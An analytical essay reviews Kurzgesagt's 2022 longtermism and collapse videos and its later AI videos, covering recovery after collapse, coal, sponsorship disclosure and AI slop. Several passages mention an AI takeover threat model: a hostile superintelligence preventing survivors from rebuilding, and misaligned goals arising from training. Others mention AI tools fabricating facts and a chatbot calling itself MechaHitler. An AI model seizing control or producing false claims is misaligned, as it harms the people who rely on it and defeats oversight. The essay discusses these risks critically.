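The second half of the video relies less on history, and its argument about food is good. About one billion of the world's eight billion people work in agriculture. If 99% of people died at random, the 80 million survivors would include about 10 million farm workers, so the chance that nobody would remember how to grow food is effectively zero.

Many survivors would still have to take up farming to feed everyone. As fuel, fertilizer and machinery ran out, agriculture might come to resemble that of the Roman Empire, where around 90% of people lived off the land. Then 72 million survivors would have to farm, and each experienced worker would need to train about six beginners. That sounds manageable, at least if stored food lasted until the first harvest.

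Deaths would not be random, though. A nuclear war might kill a larger share of city-dwellers and spare more of the rural poor, many of whom farm plots of less than two hectares and would be least affected by losing tractors. Farmers would then make up more than an eighth of the survivors. But if the survivors came mainly from rich countries and only 2% of them had farmed, those 1.6 million people would each have to teach about 44 others to farm.

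Recovery would also depend on where the survivors lived. Random deaths would leave five people in a village of 500, and no institution would keep enough staff to function. If the same 80 million people lived in a few undamaged countries, they would still have governments, hospitals and power stations. Australia, for example, produces about six times as many calories as its people consume. So assuming random deaths helps the argument about farmers but makes most other parts of recovery harder.

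Luisa Rodriguez, who has researched collapse with guidance from MacAskill, also thinks survival is likely. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, she guesses that the number of survivors would have to fall to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 before extinction became more likely than not. The video's 80 million survivors are a thousand times the higher number.

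MacAskill sensibly warns about comparisons with small ancient populations. He was healthy at six, when he weighed 20 kilograms, but he would die if he shrank to that weight now. Similarly, a population that has just fallen from eight billion to 80 million has lost nearly everyone who knew how its institutions worked, unlike one that grew to 80 million with institutions suited to its size.

### Would industry come back?

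Libraries would help, and the video's claim about them holds up even if war destroyed every library in the nuclear-armed countries and their allies. At least 230,000 would remain, according to the limited data in MacAskill's notes. But books are less useful for skills people learn by practice. The notes describe how Tasmanians gradually lost complex tools, and eventually stopped eating fish, after rising seas cut them off from Australia. They had no libraries, but the case shows that isolated groups can lose techniques over many generations.

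The philosopher Karim Jebari doubts that industry would return as reliably as farming. *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* reports his reasoning that many societies invented agriculture independently, but only one invented industrial mass production. China and Bengal had most of the usual ingredients for industrialization, including large manufacturing sectors, and still didn't industrialize first, so Britain may have been lucky.

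This weakens the narrator's reasoning from the 12,000-year gap, since one success is little evidence of how long the next would take. But the evidence for luck is also limited, because Britain's machines and empire spread so quickly after it industrialized that nobody can know what China or Bengal would have done alone. Survivors would also have an advantage over eighteenth-century inventors, because they would know that electricity and engines work and could look for the instructions.

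Rodriguez tried to put numbers on recovery in an unfinished draft that she wrote in 2019 and 2020. She assumed a severe setback, all the way to hunting and gathering, and guessed that rebuilding would take 100 to 3,700 years, or up to 33,000 years on pessimistic assumptions. She then asked how likely humanity was to avoid natural extinction for that long, with a risk of one in 870,000 a year, and got odds of 97% to 99.99%. (A wait of 33,000 years actually gives about 96%.)

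Those percentages are the chance of surviving until recovery, assuming recovery is only a matter of time. They therefore exclude the possibility Jebari has in mind, in which people survive but never industrialize. When Rodriguez released the draft in 2022, she thought permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely than she had before, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for a very long time.

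Several viewers made the related complaint that the video explains how survivors could rebuild but not how they would cooperate. Kemp offers some reassurance, arguing that the looting and mass panic of disaster films is largely a myth. But people who stay calm in the first weeks may still be unable to organize work as complex as running a steelworks.

### Coal

The video's only specific policy advice is to stop using easily reached coal. The figures in What We Owe The Future suggest that more of this coal is left for rebuilding after a collapse than the narrator implies. From 1800 to 1850, the world used 44 exajoules of energy (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). A single American coal mine, North Antelope Rochelle, holds about 24 exajoules, more than half that amount. In 2010, the world's surface coal reserves held 7,800 exajoules, compared with about 7,400 from all the fossil fuels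 burned between 1800 and 1980.

A collapse in the next few decades would therefore leave plenty of coal for one recovery. The argument matters more for a collapse a century or more away, or for a second collapse after a recovery. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* compares resources to apples on a tree, where each civilization picks the lowest ones, so the next needs a longer ladder.

A second collapse would also be more likely than the first one seemed. MacAskill illustrates this with someone who is 90% sure that the risk of collapse is 1% per century and 10% sure that it is 40%, which gives an overall risk of about 5%. If a collapse happens, the probability that the risk is 40% rises from 10% to 82%, and the probability of another collapse after recovery rises to 33%.

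MacAskill once suggested buying a coal mine to keep its coal in the ground. The forum post *Should we buy coal mines?* advises against it. A 20-year lease on the North Antelope Rochelle mine would cost more than $6 billion, including payments for lost royalties and land cleanup, and American law requires companies that lease federal coal to mine it.

A commenter on the post also estimated how much leaving coal in the ground would help recovery. He put the chance of a relevant collapse at 2% and the chance of no industrial recovery afterwards at 5%, or one in a thousand overall. Leaving an extra 1% of the world's coal in the ground, he estimated, would cost about $500 billion and reduce existential risk by five in a million. Clean energy research looked like a better use of the money. These are rough guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for longtermists to have good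 reason to spend money on preserving coal. Climate change is a much stronger reason to stop burning it.

### Does likely recovery undercut the warning?

The narrator warns that a collapse could be an existential catastrophe, then partly undercuts the warning by arguing that it probably wouldn't be. One effective altruist came away thinking that humanity would "definitely make it back", which is more optimistic than the script but an understandable reading of it.

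A small chance of failure can matter a great deal if enough depends on it. Suppose the commenter's numbers are right and the collapse would kill 99% of people. A 2% chance of collapse then means about 160 million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the first video's 100 trillion future people means an expected loss of 100 billion lives. But if fewer than 30 billion people are still to come, as Geruso and Spears calculate, the expected loss of future lives is under 30 million, and the immediate deaths become the larger concern. On a person-affecting view, the immediate deaths are the larger concern in both cases.

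The video also doesn't consider that civilization could recover under bad government. Haydn Belfield, whose work on collapse MacAskill cites, thinks unrecoverable collapse is unlikely and worries more about which political systems would dominate the recovered world. A rebuilt industrial tyranny would count as a recovery on Kurzgesagt's terms, since the narrator measures progress in crops, power grids and factories.

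### The advertisement and the viewers

The narrator ends by saying that Kurzgesagt made the video "together with" MacAskill and recommends his book. The narrator never uses the word "sponsored", but the written description, reproduced in Vacilando's *Is Civilization on the Brink of Collapse?*, does. A second advertisement then presents the studio's own world map poster as a cure for "existential dread".

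One of the three counterintuitive claims the narrator picks out from the book is that new technologies such as AI and synthetic biology pose risks at least as grave as those of climate change. The passage on engineered viruses gives viewers some reason to believe this about biology, but the script has no argument about AI. The comparison is also less bold than it sounds, because MacAskill finds it hard to see how even extreme warming could lead directly to the collapse of civilization, as he writes in a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022).

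The video also claims that the world has too few people. This claim depends on the same disputed questions about population that "The Last Human" raises. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* says the book gets overpopulation and economic growth "astonishingly wrong". The video states its conclusion without giving the arguments on either side.

Finally, the narrator claims that recycling and refusing to fly matter little compared with where people donate and which careers they choose. This is plausible for someone with money to give or a career still to plan, but the narrator gives no figures. The claim is also in slight tension with the advice about coal, though the two are consistent if coal is mainly a matter for governments.

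In many highly rated comments, viewers objected that the video never answers the question in its title. The studio briefly added "And Could We Recover?" to the title, then apparently removed it. The video does answer that added question. On the original question, it compares humanity to a drunk teenager but doesn't estimate how likely a collapse is.

Others called the video Eurocentric. That charge is too strong, since the narrator mentions Aksum, Teotihuacan and Hiroshima, but the historical argument rests mainly on Rome and the Black Death. Some viewers also wanted the video to cover supervolcanoes and asteroids, or thought that concern for hypothetical future people distracted from suffering now.

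One effective altruist listed what friends had taken from the video: civilizations have collapsed before, people would most likely recover, and everyone should stop burning coal. The friends already agreed about coal because of climate change. The video left them unsure what longtermism was, which isn't surprising, since the narrator never uses the word and introduces effective altruism only in the advertisement. A *New York Times* essay by MacAskill cleared this up and made them keener to read his book.

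## How do the two videos compare with what Kurzgesagt later said about AI?

Kurzgesagt barely mentioned AI in the two 2022 videos. In August 2024 it devoted a whole video to AI, focusing on the danger of superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. In 2025 it addressed a problem that affects the studio directly, the large number of cheaply made AI videos that compete with its own.

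### What the 2022 videos left out

The narrator of "The Last Human" never mentions AI, according to the transcript in Coconote's *The Future of Humanity*. The narrator pairs humanity's achievements with its dangers. People can deflect asteroids but have invented nuclear weapons. They discovered antibiotics but carry diseases around the world in days, and the industry that made them rich has changed the atmosphere. In the collapse video, which VoiceTube transcribes, the main threats are nuclear war and engineered viruses, and AI comes up once, in the advertisement for MacAskill's book.

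Effective altruists soon objected to how little the videos said about AI. William Kiely complained about the first video four days after its release, and another forum user objected on the day the second came out that it mentioned AI only in the book plug. Kiely guessed that AI would have spoiled the hopeful mood. Lizka's thread gives this some support, since one commenter there was delighted by how inspired the YouTube comments were, though Kiely replied that the newest comments were less glowing than the top ones. Some viewers of the collapse video objected even to its passing mention of AI, because they thought human-level AI was very far off. A longer treatment might well have lost part of the audience in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The studio may have said little about AI for that reason, but this is unconfirmed.

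Leaving out AI affects the arguments as well as the list of risks. "The Last Human" says that people would be fairly safe from extinction once they had spread across the solar system. A hostile superintelligence, however, could follow them there. One commenter in Lizka's thread added a condition that the video leaves out, writing that the risk falls to almost nothing "assuming civilization survives the Singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI outgrows human control.

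The collapse video's argument has the same gap. Survivors of a plague or a nuclear war could plant seeds and reopen libraries because the disaster would be over. If an AI had caused the collapse, it might still be running and might prevent survivors from rebuilding.

### "Humanity's Final Invention"

Kurzgesagt released *A.I. ‐ Humanity's Final Invention?* on 6 August 2024. The narrator describes intelligence as the ability to learn things and use them to solve problems. He says "Intelligence is power" and that humans rule the planet because they have the most intelligence.

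Most animals have only narrow intelligence, suited to a few tasks, because brains use a lot of energy. Human intelligence gradually became general, "from a screwdriver to a multi-tool". The narrator describes the history of AI in the same terms, comparing the programs of the 1960s to flatworms and the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 to perhaps a bee. Later systems taught themselves from huge amounts of data, in ways their makers don't fully understand. ChatGPT was a big step up, but the narrator still calls it narrow and says it doesn't understand what it writes. That is hard to reconcile with the narrator's remark that ChatGPT improved on all benchmarks at once, and this description of AI quickly became dated.

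The next step is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could learn any mental task a human can. The narrator says most AI researchers expect it this century, "maybe already in a few years". The main evidence on Kurzgesagt's sources page is a survey of 289 machine-learning researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform typical paid workers at over 90% of economically relevant tasks by 2060. The page also cites a philosopher who thinks AGI is impossible in principle, a view the narrator doesn't mention.

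The narrator says that even an AGI no smarter than an average person would disrupt civilization, because it would be software. The narrator imagines a million copies working around the clock and thinking ten times as fast as humans. That equals the working time of 42 million scientists on 40-hour weeks, about five times as many as the roughly 8 million in the world. The comparison assumes that each copy is as good as a scientist and that research never has to wait for experiments.

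The narrator also says people could copy AGIs endlessly if they had enough storage. Storage is relatively cheap, but Kurzgesagt acknowledges on its sources page that running the copies is expensive. The page cites a 2023 estimate that ChatGPT's computing hardware cost nearly $700,000 a day.

Finally, an AGI that could do AI research would help build better AI, which would then be better at the research. This feedback loop might produce a superintelligence within months or years, or it might take decades. The script on the sources page, which looks like an earlier draft, is more alarming here than the finished narration. In that script, some researchers fear that the process "may be inevitable". The narrator leaves that out and says, "This is all speculative."

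The weakest part of the argument is the step from AI being powerful to AI being dangerous. The narrator says nobody knows what a superintelligence would want, then points out that humans have not been kind to less intelligent animals. But humans evolved by competing for food and territory, whereas engineers train AI systems to be useful. The usual reply, which the narrator never explains, is that training may fail to produce the goals the engineers intended. Researchers call this the alignment problem.

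This gap is surprising because Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about alignment, gave the studio feedback on the script. Anton Rodenhauser, the 2022 commenter who wanted effective altruists to take jobs at Kurzgesagt, had said that videos like Miles's would be even better with the studio's expertise.

The narrator ends by saying that a superintelligence might be "a god in a box" that brings wealth and happiness, or might end humanity. The narrator is certain only that rich companies are racing to build more powerful AI, and that "whatever our future is, we are running towards it".

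### From unborn trillions to the people watching

| | "The Last Human" | Collapse video | AI video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Asteroids, nuclear weapons, disease, climate change | Nuclear war, engineered pandemics | Superintelligence, human misuse of AGI |
| Future generations | The reason the present matters | The reason permanent collapse would be so bad | Hardly mentioned |
| Tone | Hopeful | Reassuring, with a warning | Uneasy and undecided |
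| Requests to viewers | Think long-term, share the new channels | Leave coal in the ground, read the book | Take an online course, buy merchandise |

The biggest change is that the AI video doesn't count future people or appeal on their behalf. Its argument doesn't depend on them, because AGI in "a few years" would affect the viewers themselves. Someone who holds a person-affecting view, and so sees no loss in people never being born, could accept the whole argument.

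The narrator's account of progress also changes. In 2022 the narrator expected progress to come from a larger population, but in 2024 the extra problem solvers are copies of a program. If progress does come from these copies, one of the practical arguments for a large population becomes much weaker.

The 2024 AI video is less hopeful than the two earlier videos but more candid about uncertainty. In "The Last Human", the narrator asked viewers to take the estimates with "a gigantic grain of salt" but still based a conclusion on them, while in the AI video the narrator reaches almost no conclusion.

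The AI video also gives viewers the least to do. After the collapse video, they could support a coal policy or think about their careers. The 2024 AI video warns of human extinction but gives no practical advice. The only preparation it offers is in its advertisements, for the online learning company Brilliant and for a joke "survival kit" of Kurzgesagt products that includes a towel, a set of three odd socks and an "AI-proof" paper notebook.

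### The dispute over disclosure

Within two days of the video's release, users of the social network X were writing notes about its funding. X lets users propose notes that add context to a post, and other users rate them. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024) preserves one note in which a user wrote that Open Philanthropy sponsored Kurzgesagt and some of the video's sources. The user complained that the studio disclosed this only on its sources page, not in the video, description or pinned comment.

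The complaint is right about the video and its description. The narrator never mentions Open Philanthropy, and the description names Brilliant as the sponsor. The credits were easier to find in 2022, when Kurzgesagt named each video's backer in its description. The descriptions differ because Open Philanthropy and MacAskill sponsored the 2022 videos, while Brilliant sponsored this one.

The disclosure on the sources page is unusually thorough. Kurzgesagt writes that Open Philanthropy "is a sponsor" and that it "had no influence on the content and messages of this video". The studio also labels sources whose authors or publishers had received money from Open Philanthropy, including two of the four works it cites on self-improvement and the intelligence explosion. It applies the same label to Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its three advisers, because he worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT,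 when he advised the studio.

The statement about influence may well be true, and a funder that supports much of a research field will appear in many honest bibliographies. But the studio should have mentioned its connection to Open Philanthropy in the description. Open Philanthropy pays for work on the risk the video describes, so the connection matters more than it would in a video about ants. Few viewers also follow links. If they opened the sources page at the same rate as viewers of "The Last Human" clicked through to 80,000 Hours, fewer than one in a thousand would have seen the disclosure.

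A second note in the Birdwatch Archive is less accurate. According to it, Kurzgesagt had received $2.8 million from "a heavily pro AI pause organization", but the two contracts together came to about twice that sum. The description of the funder is also doubtful, because the studio's labels show that Open Philanthropy had given money to OpenAI, which was trying to build AGI. Each archived page records one user rating a note as helpful, which isn't enough to show that X displayed either note to everyone.

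### The slop problem

According to TheTVDB's *AI Slop Is Killing Our Channel* (2025), Kurzgesagt released a 12-minute video on 7 October 2025 about AI slop, meaning low-quality content mass-produced with generative AI. This time the danger comes from existing systems that make mistakes. According to the transcript in InfoCaptor's *AI Slop Is Killing Our Channel*, the narrator calls current AI "a very complex hammer" that doesn't understand what it is doing.

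The narrator accuses AI companies of training their models on artists' work without paying for it, and warns that cheap content could take most of people's attention. The more interesting complaint is that AI can be unreliable. The studio had tried AI research tools on several projects, which the narrator combines into one imaginary video about brown dwarfs, objects too small to become proper stars. More than 80% of the information the tools supplied was solid. The staff couldn't trace the rest, and outside experts questioned exactly the same facts. One of the sources the tools cited seemed to be AI-written.

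A few weeks later the staff found another channel's video that repeated the invented facts and had hundreds of thousands of views. An AI tool researching the subject could then cite that video as a source, so an error would gain credibility each time someone published it.

That loop is plausible and worth worrying about, but the story only illustrates it and can't be used to estimate an error rate. The narrator doesn't name the tools, which were those of 2025, or say how many facts the staff checked. The studio also has a commercial interest in the subject. The narrator says channels like Kurzgesagt could become "unfeasible" if slop wins, then asks viewers to buy a calendar. The studio still accepts AI as a search aid and for programming animation tools, but promises that people will keep making the videos and that it would "rather quit than make AI slop".

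In the summer of 2026, YouTube's automatic detector wrongly classed a Kurzgesagt video as AI-generated and limited its reach. Kotzer (2026), in *YouTube Mistakenly Penalizes Popular Science Channel Kurzgesagt For AI-Generated Slop*, reports that the studio had noticed odd swings in its view counts before the video, about microscopic predators, drew some of the worst numbers in the channel's history. YouTube confirmed the error. Kurzgesagt made it public on 31 July, took the video down and promised to upload an altered version. It praised its contacts at YouTube and hoped the bug was fixed "for now".

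The mistake also weakens a detail of the 2025 video. The studio had cited a 72% match from a detection tool as one reason for thinking that its suspicious source was AI-written. A similar tool had now misjudged the studio. Kotzer points out that Kurzgesagt's flat, minimalist style is now everywhere and that AI models have learned it, which might help to explain the error.

By December 2026, other people were using AI to make look-alike Kurzgesagt videos. *AI and the Necessary Pain of Creation* (Kottke, 2026) quotes the studio's response. The studio calls the imitations "literal garbage" but says the larger threat is to "The Pain of Creation". Beginners can usually recognize good work before they can produce it, and the studio thinks people improve by working through that frustration. Generative AI lets them skip it, which is a loss for someone who wants to become an animator. The objection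 is weaker for someone who only wants a picture, and it has little to do with why copying another studio's style for profit is wrong.

### Where the outreach went

The people and organizations around the 2022 videos also shifted their focus towards AI. MacAskill has worked on it at the research group Forethought since 2025, and a reading list from NAISI includes an interview with him called "Why the 'intelligence explosion' might be too fast to handle". His book already included AI among the risks, so this is mostly a change of emphasis.

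80,000 Hours, which gained few subscribers from its link under "The Last Human", now has a YouTube channel called AI in Context. 80,000 Hours reports that the channel's first video, "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence", has passed 10 million views, and that its second, about the chatbot that called itself MechaHitler, has passed 3 million. "The Last Human" had 12.4 million views after nearly two years on one of YouTube's largest educational channels. A new channel could therefore reach a similar-sized audience with a video about AI risk, without Kurzgesagt's subscribers and without first persuading viewers to care about the far future.

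The first of these videos presents AI 2027, a fictional forecast whose lead author, Kokotajlo, used to advise Kurzgesagt. For the third, the team adapted *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, because it wanted to go through a complete argument that humans could lose control of AI. It also built a web page to help viewers decide what to do next, and admitted that it could have made the next steps clearer in the past. Kurzgesagt's AI video included neither the full argument nor the next steps. One commenter thought the third video might be too technical for a general audience, and another wanted the web page to suggest donations as well as jobs.

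None of this is evidence that the 2022 videos caused the turn towards AI. The funder, Open Philanthropy, was interested in AI before then, and points to a 2016 essay in which its co-founder Holden Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 10%. ChatGPT, released three months after the collapse video, is a much more likely reason for the public's interest. Kurzgesagt's narrator says AI "didn't seem that big of a deal for most people" before it. The threat to the studio's income is an even simpler explanation for its campaign against slop.
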